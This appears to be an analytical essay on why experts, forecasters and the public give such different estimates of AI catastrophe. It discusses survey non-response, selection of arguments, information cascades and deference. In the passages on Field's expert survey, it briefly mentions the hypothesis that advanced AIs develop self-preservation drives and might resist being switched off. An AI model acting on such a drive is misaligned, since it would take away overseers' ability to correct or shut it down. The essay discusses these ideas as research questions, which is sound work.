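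For the 2023 survey, the team looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were 61% as likely to answer as the average person on the list. The figures were 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. These gaps probably had little effect on the 5% median. The median was the same in industry and academia, and women were about a tenth of the field. Respondents who had studied in Asia had a higher median, 10%, so more answers from Asia might have raised the result. However, these comparisons don't show whether views about extinction affected who answered, because two people with the same job and citation count can hold opposite views.

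Researchers know very little about the opinions of people who don't answer surveys. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey asked when machines would reach human-level intelligence, and one keynote speaker at an AI conference refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". To learn what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random and pressed them by email to reply, according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Three did, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the average respondent in their group. This is some evidence against the fear that sceptics had stayed away, but three people are far too few to settle it, and these three replied only after being pressed.

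Grace's 2024 wave included a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it. Two of them declined because they expected such research to have effects they didn't want to contribute to, like campaigns to slow AI or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. People who declined for those reasons would probably have given low estimates.

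Survey teams can hide the subject to make it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views. Grace's 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and extinction did not come up until the third page of questions at the earliest. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have left in protest. The consent form in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, said that people would answer questions about AI safety and read about an AI threat model (an account of how AI could do harm) or something similar. This is more candid, but it gives people who find the subject silly a reason to stop there.

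Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, compared with 9% for those who had thought a lot about the subject. People already campaigning about AI risk therefore can't have produced the headline result. But the survey could still be missing sceptics who had thought hard about the subject and didn't answer.

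Commenters on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, debated how much the results could be skewed by who responded. One commenter, lilly, argued that unconcerned researchers were less likely to open the survey, and noted that leading medical journals expect response rates above 60%. Paul Christiano asked how large the effect could be. Suppose 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were three times as likely to respond as the rest, their true share would be about 20%. Christiano thought a factor of three implausible, because response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most. With a factor of 1.5, the true share might be 30% if the more worried researchers were more likely to respond, or 50% if they were less likely to.

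The same method can test the median. If the 47% who answered 10% or more on the general wording had been three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true median would be at about the 34th percentile of the answers received, which is probably between 1% and 5%. Non-response could make AI researchers look more worried than they are, but even an implausibly strong effect would probably leave their median above the superforecasters' 0.38%.

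### Which arguments get found and spread

Selection can affect which arguments get developed as well as which people take part. Nuño Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, argues that a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into the opposing arguments. Someone who finds the case for danger absurd usually moves on to something else. An engineer who sees only slow progress in AI may leave with a half-formed objection that nobody develops.

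Sempere quotes a Samotsvety colleague who compared this with Christian apologetics, the defence of Christianity by argument. More people defend the faith full-time than attack it full-time, so a newcomer finds a prepared answer to every common objection. Even a fair-minded newcomer may mistake the defenders' extra work for a better case.

Sempere thinks this imbalance also distorts conversations between two people. Each newcomer arrives with a different objection, and an experienced advocate answers it. Suppose ten newcomers each have a different objection, each with an independent 20% chance of defeating the case for high risk. Every newcomer would be right to think their own objection will probably fail, yet the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real objections overlap, and few would defeat the whole case, so the true figure would be lower. Believers in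 high risk can also use the same arithmetic, since ten unlikely routes to catastrophe may together make catastrophe likely.

One critic replied that people had perhaps put more effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, though mostly shallow effort, such as editorials and office disputes. The critic also thought that the imbalance matters less as a debate gets older. Searching ten times as hard gives one side a large advantage when the debate has only ten arguments, but a much smaller one when it has a thousand, because few important points remain to be found. This reply holds only if people searched seriously for arguments on both sides early on, and shallow effort may not have been enough. Sempere also notes that many early arguments assumed kinds of AI very unlike today's systems, so the search may have had to start again.

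The critic's other reply seems stronger. Outside the safety community, selection may work in the opposite direction, because the idea of machines overthrowing humanity sounds like science fiction and people dismiss it before examining it. Some arguments for high risk may also never circulate. The most alarming would be a demonstration that a dangerous AI is easy to build, which a responsible person would keep secret. Outsiders can't tell how many such arguments exist, if any.

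Sempere's argument implies that someone who has read mostly one side's best work should trust their overall impression less. The case for danger could still be right. As the Samotsvety discussion acknowledges, defenders of evolution also have prepared answers to every creationist objection, and they are right. Sempere aimed the argument mainly at people who were 80% sure of catastrophe, and still put the probability at about 10% by 2070. Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their own case at length, so the imbalance may now be smaller.

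## Closeness to the technology and knowledge of the arguments

Safety researchers have usually read more about AI risk than other AI researchers, and staff at the leading companies work with systems that outsiders have not yet seen. If this extra knowledge explains their estimates, other people have a reason to move their own estimates closer to theirs. But people who already believed in the danger, or in the technology, were more likely to seek out that reading and those jobs, so their estimates may reflect those earlier beliefs rather than greater knowledge of the risk.

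### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), Donald MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to say that the people who build a technology trust it most and people who know little about it fear it. MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied how US engineers made nuclear missiles accurate, sketched a curve of uncertainty about the technology. The engineers who design and test guidance systems are closest to it and have many doubts. Programme managers and military officers, who are committed to the missiles but only use the engineers' findings, have the fewest doubts and form the trough in the curve. Doubt rises again among people outside the programme, such as opponents of nuclear weapons or supporters of bombers.

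Engineers know about the failed tests and the judgement calls behind an accuracy figure. Managers see mainly the figure, and their plans depend on it. Outsiders may distrust the people who produced it, or may prefer a rival weapon.

The engineers had good reasons for doubt. The New York Review of Books, drawing on interviews with scientists and former officials, described the "bias factor", the distance between the centre of a group of missile impacts and the centre of the target. If ten missiles land close together but 500 metres east of the target, firing ten more will not help. Test missiles flew from California to the Marshall Islands, but wartime missiles would have crossed the Arctic, so engineers had to estimate this error for a route they had never tried. The test results were also among the government's most closely guarded secrets, and few outsiders could check them.

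MacKenzie's curve is a sketch with no measured values, and it describes how confident people are, not whether they are right. No country has fired a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile in war, so nobody knows whether the engineers or the managers judged the missiles' accuracy better. The Space Shuttle's engineers and managers disagreed in a similar way, but accidents later tested their views.

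Research on epidemic modelling offers one explanation of how doubts about a model get lost between the people who build it and the people who use it. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) draws on documents and 24 interviews with scientists, policymakers and advisers, and its main case is Britain's 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. In a scientific journal, modellers wrote that their model could be used to "explore" the expected effects of different control strategies, but the government's chief scientific adviser told a parliamentary inquiry that such modelling projected "what the outcome would be". Christley and colleagues argue that a model needs authority before it can guide policy, and that it gains this partly because people obscure some of its uncertainties.

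The people who built the models did not always express doubt about them, though. One scientific paper described a model that could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. A year later, a report to the government that shared an author with that paper described farm-level results as too uncertain to be of much use. If one expert can express such different levels of doubt to different audiences, AI researchers' survey answers may also depend partly on whom they think they are addressing.

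### Company researchers and academics

Confidence in AI can mean confidence that it will become very powerful or that people will be able to control it. Someone can easily have the first without the second. In the missile case, by contrast, the doubts were all about whether the technology would perform as promised.

Company researchers seem more confident than academics about how powerful AI will become. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The interviews were mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems at an increasing pace. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path from current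 systems to automated AI research. The academics were more divided, and several expected obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs would remove.

MacKenzie's curve predicts the opposite, that the people closest to the technology should doubt its performance more than people one step away. The interviewees gave several explanations for the split. A former company researcher said that staff had watched AI improve for years while arguments for a slowdown repeatedly turned out to be false. On this account, the company researchers know more, and an academic who has only read about that progress may reasonably find it less convincing.

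Other explanations involve culture. One professor said of academia that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". At the companies, leaders encourage staff to discuss it. These pressures could make academics too sceptical and company staff too credulous, so they don't show which group is closer to the truth. Some interviewees also pointed to selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia for the companies. Sceptics added that the companies have financial reasons to exaggerate.

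The four former employees had mixed views on the path to automated research. They had kept their knowledge but no longer worked with their old colleagues, so this is slightly more consistent with pressure or selection than with knowledge alone. But four people are too few to settle the question, and their inside knowledge may have been out of date.

The academics' doubts also didn't amount to dismissal. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20, including at least four of the nine academics, named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, many because they had published on self-improving AI or been recommended by another interviewee. Typical academics have probably thought less about the subject and may be more sceptical. AI has also advanced quickly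 since the interviews, which supports the company researchers on whether progress would continue but is much weaker evidence on whether it will end in catastrophe.

### What researchers worry about most

The University College London survey that O'Donovan and colleagues ran in June and July 2024 allows a much larger comparison between sectors. Of its 4,260 respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government. The open question about their greatest worry drew 3,718 answers, and the team labelled each by hand with up to three topics.

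Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the answers, less than malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%) or hype (5.1%). That share depends on how the team defined its categories, because it counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Adding both would raise the total to at most 8.4%, still a small minority. The true total could be lower, because some answers may carry more than one label and some of the added answers may concern milder harms.

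A survey that asks researchers for their main worry doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of widespread AI fraud at 95%. All of them would name extinction if they worried most about the worst harm, but none would if they worried most about the most likely one.

Comparing sectors is more informative, because everyone answered the same question. According to Responsible AI UK, the share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%). The worry about hype fits MacKenzie's picture of makers who know a product's weaknesses, but the belief that the public worries too much fits it less well. Most AI firms don't build frontier systems,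 so these results are weak evidence about the staff of the few that do.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment" and that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. The evidence for this is thin. They show that researchers have many different worries, but a group can have many different worries and be confident about each of them. To test the idea, they would have needed to ask how sure people were of their views and compare researchers who train advanced models with those who only use them.

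### Field's survey of experts

Field compared professions more directly by asking AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
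| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

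AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Safety researchers differed most from the others on whether the risks are overstated and whether people could always switch off a dangerous system, and much less on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves.

The safety group was very small. Field's percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 people, including 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers. The safety group's averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of the eight rated the statements. Most of the group had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. Still, the gap is too large for one unusual answer to explain. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1 on whether the risks are overstated,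 the group's average would have risen only to 2.14. The gap of 0.30 between academics and industry could be due to chance, since samples of 57 and 14 would often differ by that much.

Safety researchers could be placed at either end of MacKenzie's curve. They could be the doubtful makers, with industry engineers as the confident users, or they could be the critics at the far end, since many of them don't build the systems they study. The curve predicts high doubt at both ends, so it fits either way. A fair test would assign people to positions before looking at their answers, perhaps by how much of their working time they spend training or testing the most advanced models.

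Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain technical terms. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew at least a fair amount about it. For "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

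Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

### Does knowledge produce concern, or concern produce study?

Learning about AI risk may make people worried, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to learn about it. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) found a correlation of 0.47 between readers' familiarity with AI risk and their concern about it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It says that people probably study AI risk partly because they already think it matters.

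The link was weaker in Field's survey. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. The few safety researchers in the survey could have produced much of this correlation. They were about 1.4 standard deviations less inclined than the others to call the risks overstated. If they were also 1.4 standard deviations more familiar with the term, seven such people among 86 would create a correlation of about −0.15, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among everyone else.

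Knowing a term is also a poor measure of understanding the argument behind it. About half of Field's respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, and 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, so at least 14% accepted a central part of the idea without being familiar with the term.

The safety researchers in the survey were less familiar than the academics with some standard machine learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, which represent how variables depend on one another. A sceptic could reverse Field's explanation and argue that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works. The survey supports that claim about as well as it supports Field's, because the evidence for both is that each profession knows its own subject best.

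Expectations about AI progress could also explain why people who know the safety arguments are more concerned. Someone who expects current methods to lead to AGI has a practical reason to read about controlling it and more reason to fear it. Safety researchers agreed more strongly than academics that existing methods can produce AGI (3.57 versus 2.40). In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. If these expectations explain the pattern, teaching sceptics the vocabulary of AI safety will not change their minds much.

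Experiments offer a cleaner test of the effect of knowledge. Slate Star Codex found that essays on AI risk made people with little prior knowledge more concerned, while Field's short reading passages had no clear effect on experts. So knowledge probably has some effect, but both experiments exposed people to the arguments only briefly. A better study would take people who had to learn the subject whether or not it interested them, such as students on a compulsory course, and ask for their estimates before and after.

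The 2023 author survey gives a rough upper limit on how much further thought could change AI researchers' estimates. The median was 5% among respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines and 9% among those who had thought a lot, a 1.9-fold difference in odds. Even if knowledge explained the whole difference, it would be far too small to account for the AI safety leaders' 25%, although some safety leaders have presumably studied the subject much more deeply than respondents who had thought about it "a lot".

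### Agreement among people who have "engaged with the arguments"

Believers in high risk sometimes reply to sceptics that most people who have engaged with the arguments agree with them. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, who thinks such agreement is weak evidence. Trammell describes people who hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Each person judges the strength of the arguments with some random error. The unconvinced lose interest and leave. The others raise objections, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and again either leave or continue.

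Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of five rounds of argument, each round convinces 70% of those who hear it, and only those convinced go on to the next. About 240 people reach the fifth round, and 168 of them accept it. A believer can then truthfully say that 70% of the people who have heard the whole case agree with it. But if all 1,000 heard every round, and each round convinced a random 70% of them, only about 168 people, or 17%, would accept all five.

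The doubters drop out at different rounds, so each of them seems to be in a small minority. Someone who rejects the third-round argument disagrees with the 70% of its listeners who accepted it. Believers can therefore feel sure that every doubter has made a mistake, even though most people reject the case at some round.

This can happen whether the claim is true or false. If the case were much stronger and each round convinced 90% of listeners, 90% of those who heard all five rounds would believe it, up from 70%. The share of the original 1,000 who ended up convinced would rise far more, from 17% to 59%. Knowing how many people started would therefore be much more useful, but people who lose interest in AI risk after one article leave little record.

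Some evidence suggests that not all sceptics leave early. In Field's survey, 29% of those familiar with instrumental convergence still thought that future AIs will be tools without their own goals. AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave much lower estimates than the safety leaders. One commenter on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* noted that effective altruists study the case for many causes and cannot conclude that each is the most important, so they must reject some arguments they know well. Trammell's filter is therefore probably strongest in small communities whose members keep reading because the earlier arguments convinced them.

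The commenter Raemon objected that the quality of the critics' replies is evidence too. Raemon had been wary of being talked into a complicated argument, but became more worried over four years of reading critics who didn't seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence, but thought the selection effect was strong enough to make that evidence limited. Raemon's method is better than counting believers because it looks at the reasons. But a reader who already finds the case convincing may judge its critics harshly. It would be fairer to check whether critics can restate the argument in a form that its supporters accept.

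Another commenter questioned whether random errors explain why some people hold mistaken beliefs. If the remaining believers were merely unlucky, one more sound objection should change many of their minds, yet people with unusual beliefs are often very hard to persuade. The commenter thought systematic biases explain such groups better, and pointed out that people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others. This is a good objection to Trammell's model as a full account of how people come to hold false beliefs. But it doesn't strengthen the case for deferring to people who have engaged with the arguments, because agreement that comes from a shared bias is no better as evidence than agreement that comes from random errors.

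Trammell predicts that most randomly chosen people would remain unconvinced even if they were made to hear the whole case. The closest test of this is a casual AI Impacts poll of how the American public responded to arguments for AI risk. Adding counterarguments dramatically reversed the effect. The pollsters suspected that people may react to the mere existence of a counterargument. They suggested that future surveys follow each counterargument with a response, though they recognised this might reverse the result again. If people are swayed mainly by whichever side speaks last, even a random audience would need to hear several rounds from both sides before we could learn much about the arguments from its verdict.

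## What forecasters read and whom they follow

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better placed to understand human goals because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. The audience estimated the probability of AI catastrophe before and after the event, providing a rare measurement of how far one evening's exposure can move people.

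### The Harvard audience

About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 who completed both surveys. The median rose from 50% to 70%, and the shifts depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
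| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The medians overstate the change. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median moved up by one range. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer twice. The experts' average fell because two of them lowered their answers by about 20 points each. Two people are too few to support Kestin and Soares's suggestion that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments.

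If newcomers are learning something, they should move more than experts, who have already heard the arguments. But newcomers may also find it harder to spot a weak argument. The audience became more confident too, especially people with little prior familiarity. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, though sitting in a room full of worried people could also make someone feel more certain.

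Careless answering can't explain the result, since 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down. But the study had no comparison group, and an audience that heard an equally skilled sceptic might have moved just as far in the other direction. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the polling was anonymous.

A less self-selected audience might have reacted differently. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, some perhaps because they were unimpressed and left. If none of them changed their minds, the mean rise across all 129 people who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points. The organisers also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when people who had just heard surprising arguments may have understated how much they had known.

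Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in finding that the talk persuaded people. The study adapted its question from the 2023 author survey, which limited the room for slanting it. There was still room to choose what to emphasise, and the abstract gives the medians but not the six-point rise in the mean. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, so the effect may have faded.

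### What experts read

Field ran a randomised experiment on AI experts as part of the survey described earlier. Each participant read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes rapid AI progress in the near future. The fourth, the baseline, was a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

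Participants' answers moved slightly towards concern after the reading, but no text had a clear effect. Field suggests that experts have coherent worldviews that resist change. The experiment was too small to show this, because only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If answers before and after the reading had a correlation of 0.8, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 points or more on the five-point scale. That is about a third of the gap between safety researchers and academics on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. A five-minute text probably can't close most of that gap, but the experiment doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

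The experts liked Russell's text best. When Field asked what was implausible about the readings, one participant replied, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A vivid story may put off experts who would listen to a drier argument.

Experts' estimates also stayed far apart after much longer exposure to opposing arguments. In a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.12%.

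Experts' ordinary news habits have received even less study. Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed US-based scientists who had published AI-related research. About 8% of those invited took part, and 2,199 were eligible for the analysis. Respondents rated how likely AI was to cause harms such as job losses, greater inequality and threats to personal liberty.

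Scientists who paid more attention to political news saw greater risks. After adjusting for age, political views, research field and other factors, a one standard deviation increase in attention was associated with a 0.16 standard deviation increase in perceived risk. The figure for science news was 0.07, and people who followed science news also saw slightly greater benefits. These relationships are weak, and attention to both kinds of news together explained only 3.5% of the variation in perceived risk. It is also unclear which causes which, because someone who already worries about surveillance has a reason to follow politics.

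Bao didn't ask about extinction, and the survey took place in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a regular news subject. Bao and colleagues had found a similar pattern among the public, in which people who followed political news much more closely than science news were more sceptical of AI.

There is very little evidence about how reading affects experts' estimates of AI catastrophe. Only ten people at Harvard called themselves experts, Field's experiment was small and didn't ask for probabilities, and Bao studied other risks. Most of the remaining evidence on media exposure concerns the public, who may react differently from people who work on AI.

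### Vivid stories and availability cascades

News could distort estimates because, as psychologists have repeatedly found, people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic in 1973. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues, Americans thought that homicide killed more people than suicide. Suicide killed more, but newspapers report homicides far more often.

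*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, describes how a whole society can make this mistake. A newspaper reports an alarming claim, which makes the danger easier to recall. Readers judge it more likely and talk about it, and their interest leads to more coverage. The claim seems more plausible at each step even if nobody has found new evidence. Some people repeat it to protect their reputations, and activists may start such a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein accept that a cascade can be useful when it draws attention to a real danger that people had neglected.

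Availability can lower estimates of AI catastrophe as well as raise them. Nobody remembers a human extinction, and people tend to neglect disasters they have never experienced. Residents of flood plains often go without insurance until after a flood. In 2008 Yudkowsky made this argument about extinction risks in general. Films substitute for memory, but they can make the danger seem either familiar or silly. In the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a truck driver from Minnesota brought up *Terminator* and said that people relate to it, but a computer scientist may think of the same film and dismiss the subject.

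Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of such stories in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks but didn't reduce concern about immediate harms. So even a few headlines can affect the public's risk judgements, at least briefly. The experiments don't show whether the extra concern was justified, or whether the headlines would affect someone who reads about AI risk every day.

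### Polls around the September 2026 warnings

In September 2026, leading figures in the AI industry publicly warned about the dangers of AI and called for slower development. If news coverage strongly affects risk perception, public concern should have risen afterward. Very few polls allow a fair before-and-after comparison, because even small differences in wording can change the answers.

The best match comes from a question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected more harm, up from 44% in April 2025. The figure was 53% at the end of September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Public opinion therefore became more negative before the warnings but not after them. However, someone could become much more worried about extinction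 without changing their answer to a question about everyday life.

Pollsters have asked about extinction for longer, but there is no good comparison for September. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) recorded 43% in November of that year, and MarketingProfs reported 36% for a YouGov survey in late 2024. During 2025, YouGov found concern rising again. The fall after spring 2023, when AI risk was prominent in the news, is consistent with fear fading as coverage declines, but the public may also have grown used to chatbots.

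The overall figures combine two different political trends. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so those alone can't explain the difference. The two groups may follow different news sources or trust different people. *In AI We Trust* (2025) found that the link between Americans' media diets and their trust in the people and organisations managing AI also differs between liberals and conservatives.

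Other polls don't show whether the September warnings changed public opinion. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and in October the Associated Press reported 64%. Different pollsters produced the two figures, so the lower one is not evidence that the warnings reassured people. A Politico poll from mid-September found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), but there was no earlier wave to compare it with.

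A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* called YouGov's extinction question ambiguous because someone may be "very concerned" about even a 1% chance of extinction.

### How an information cascade works

People can also adopt an estimate because they trust the person who gave it. This is often sensible, since nobody can check everything. But when many people defer to each other, they can agree on an answer that rests on very little evidence. Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of it in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

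Suppose AI is either dangerous or safe, and both seem equally likely at first. Four forecasters each do private research, which gives the right answer two times in three. They announce their conclusions in turn.

1. Ann has only her own research to go on, so she announces what it suggests. She says "dangerous".
2. Ben's research also suggests danger, so he agrees. If it had suggested safety, the two findings would have cancelled out, and he would have gone with his own.
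3. Cara's research suggests that AI is safe. But she can infer that Ann and Ben both found signs of danger, and two findings outweigh one. The odds of danger are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, so she says "dangerous".
4. Dan realises that Cara would have said "dangerous" whatever she had found, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also says "dangerous", as does everyone after him.

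The first two forecasters are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, their findings cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. One cascade in five is therefore wrong, no matter how many people join it. If 59 forecasters instead announced their own findings without listening to each other, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

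Everyone in this example reasons correctly, but real people may count a repeated opinion as new evidence. Suppose a newcomer starts at 5% and thinks each independent expert who is worried should double the odds of catastrophe. Three worried experts would raise the newcomer's estimate to 30%. If two of them had simply adopted the third's view, the estimate should have risen only to about 10%.

AI forecasters usually give probabilities, which give more information than a label of "dangerous" or "safe". Many publish their reasons, so readers can sometimes see who has done original work. Cascades are more likely where people hear only conclusions, such as "everyone here is worried" or "no serious researcher believes this". A cascade can collapse quickly, because one good piece of public evidence may outweigh the few findings that started it.

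Deferring to others can push forecasters' estimates up or down, depending on whom they follow. Field cites two prominent computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who put it below 1%. Forecasters who defer to either man would share his error, overestimating the risk if Yampolskiy is too pessimistic or underestimating it if LeCun is too optimistic.

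### Whom AI forecasters defer to

In October 2022, Sam Clarke, a researcher in AI governance, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites with many posts about AI risk, whom they deferred to most on AI timelines (forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive). Clarke had argued that people who share their timelines should say whom they are deferring to, since listeners may otherwise count one person's opinion several times. Ninety-one people answered, and each could name up to three people, in order. Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long and widely read report on timelines, was among the most common choices.

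The survey shows that some people in this community knowingly rely on the same few forecasters. It doesn't show how common this is, because anyone could answer and people who defer to nobody had less reason to take part. It also doesn't show how much weight respondents gave to the people they named. The survey was about timelines, not catastrophe, but someone who adopts another person's early date for advanced AI will probably also raise their own estimate of catastrophe this century.

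Nobody seems to have run a matching survey among AI sceptics, academics or superforecasters. Without one, Clarke's results can't show that worried forecasters defer more than unworried ones. People may also sometimes defer without realizing it, such as when they forget where they first heard a number.

### The effective number of opinions

Statisticians can measure how much information a group loses when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* people each give an estimate, their errors all have the same variance, σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when everyone makes exactly the same error.

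The variance of the group's average error is the sum of *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

An average of *m* independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

If the errors of 59 people have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, averaging their answers is only about as useful as averaging the answers of three equally accurate people whose errors are independent (59 / (1 + 58 × 0.3) = 59 / 18.4, or about 3).

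| Error correlation | 10 people | 59 people | 1,321 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59 | 1,321 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 37 | 93 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

As a group grows, its effective number of independent opinions approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.3 limits a survey of any size to about 3.3. Adding people from a different circle helps much more than adding people from the same one. With a correlation of 0.3 within each circle and none between them, 59 people split evenly between two circles would count as about six independent opinions.

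Moderate deference is enough to produce a correlation of 0.3 between forecasters' errors. Suppose everyone in a group gives their own independent research 60% of the weight in their estimate and gives one admired person's opinion the other 40%. If that opinion is as accurate as each member's own research, the correlation between members' errors is 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or 0.31.

Forecasters who mix an admired person's opinion with their own cut the variance of their own error by almost half. But when 59 forecasters all defer to the same person, their average has nearly ten times the error variance it would have had without deference. Most of that increase would disappear if the admired person had a tenth of the others' error variance.

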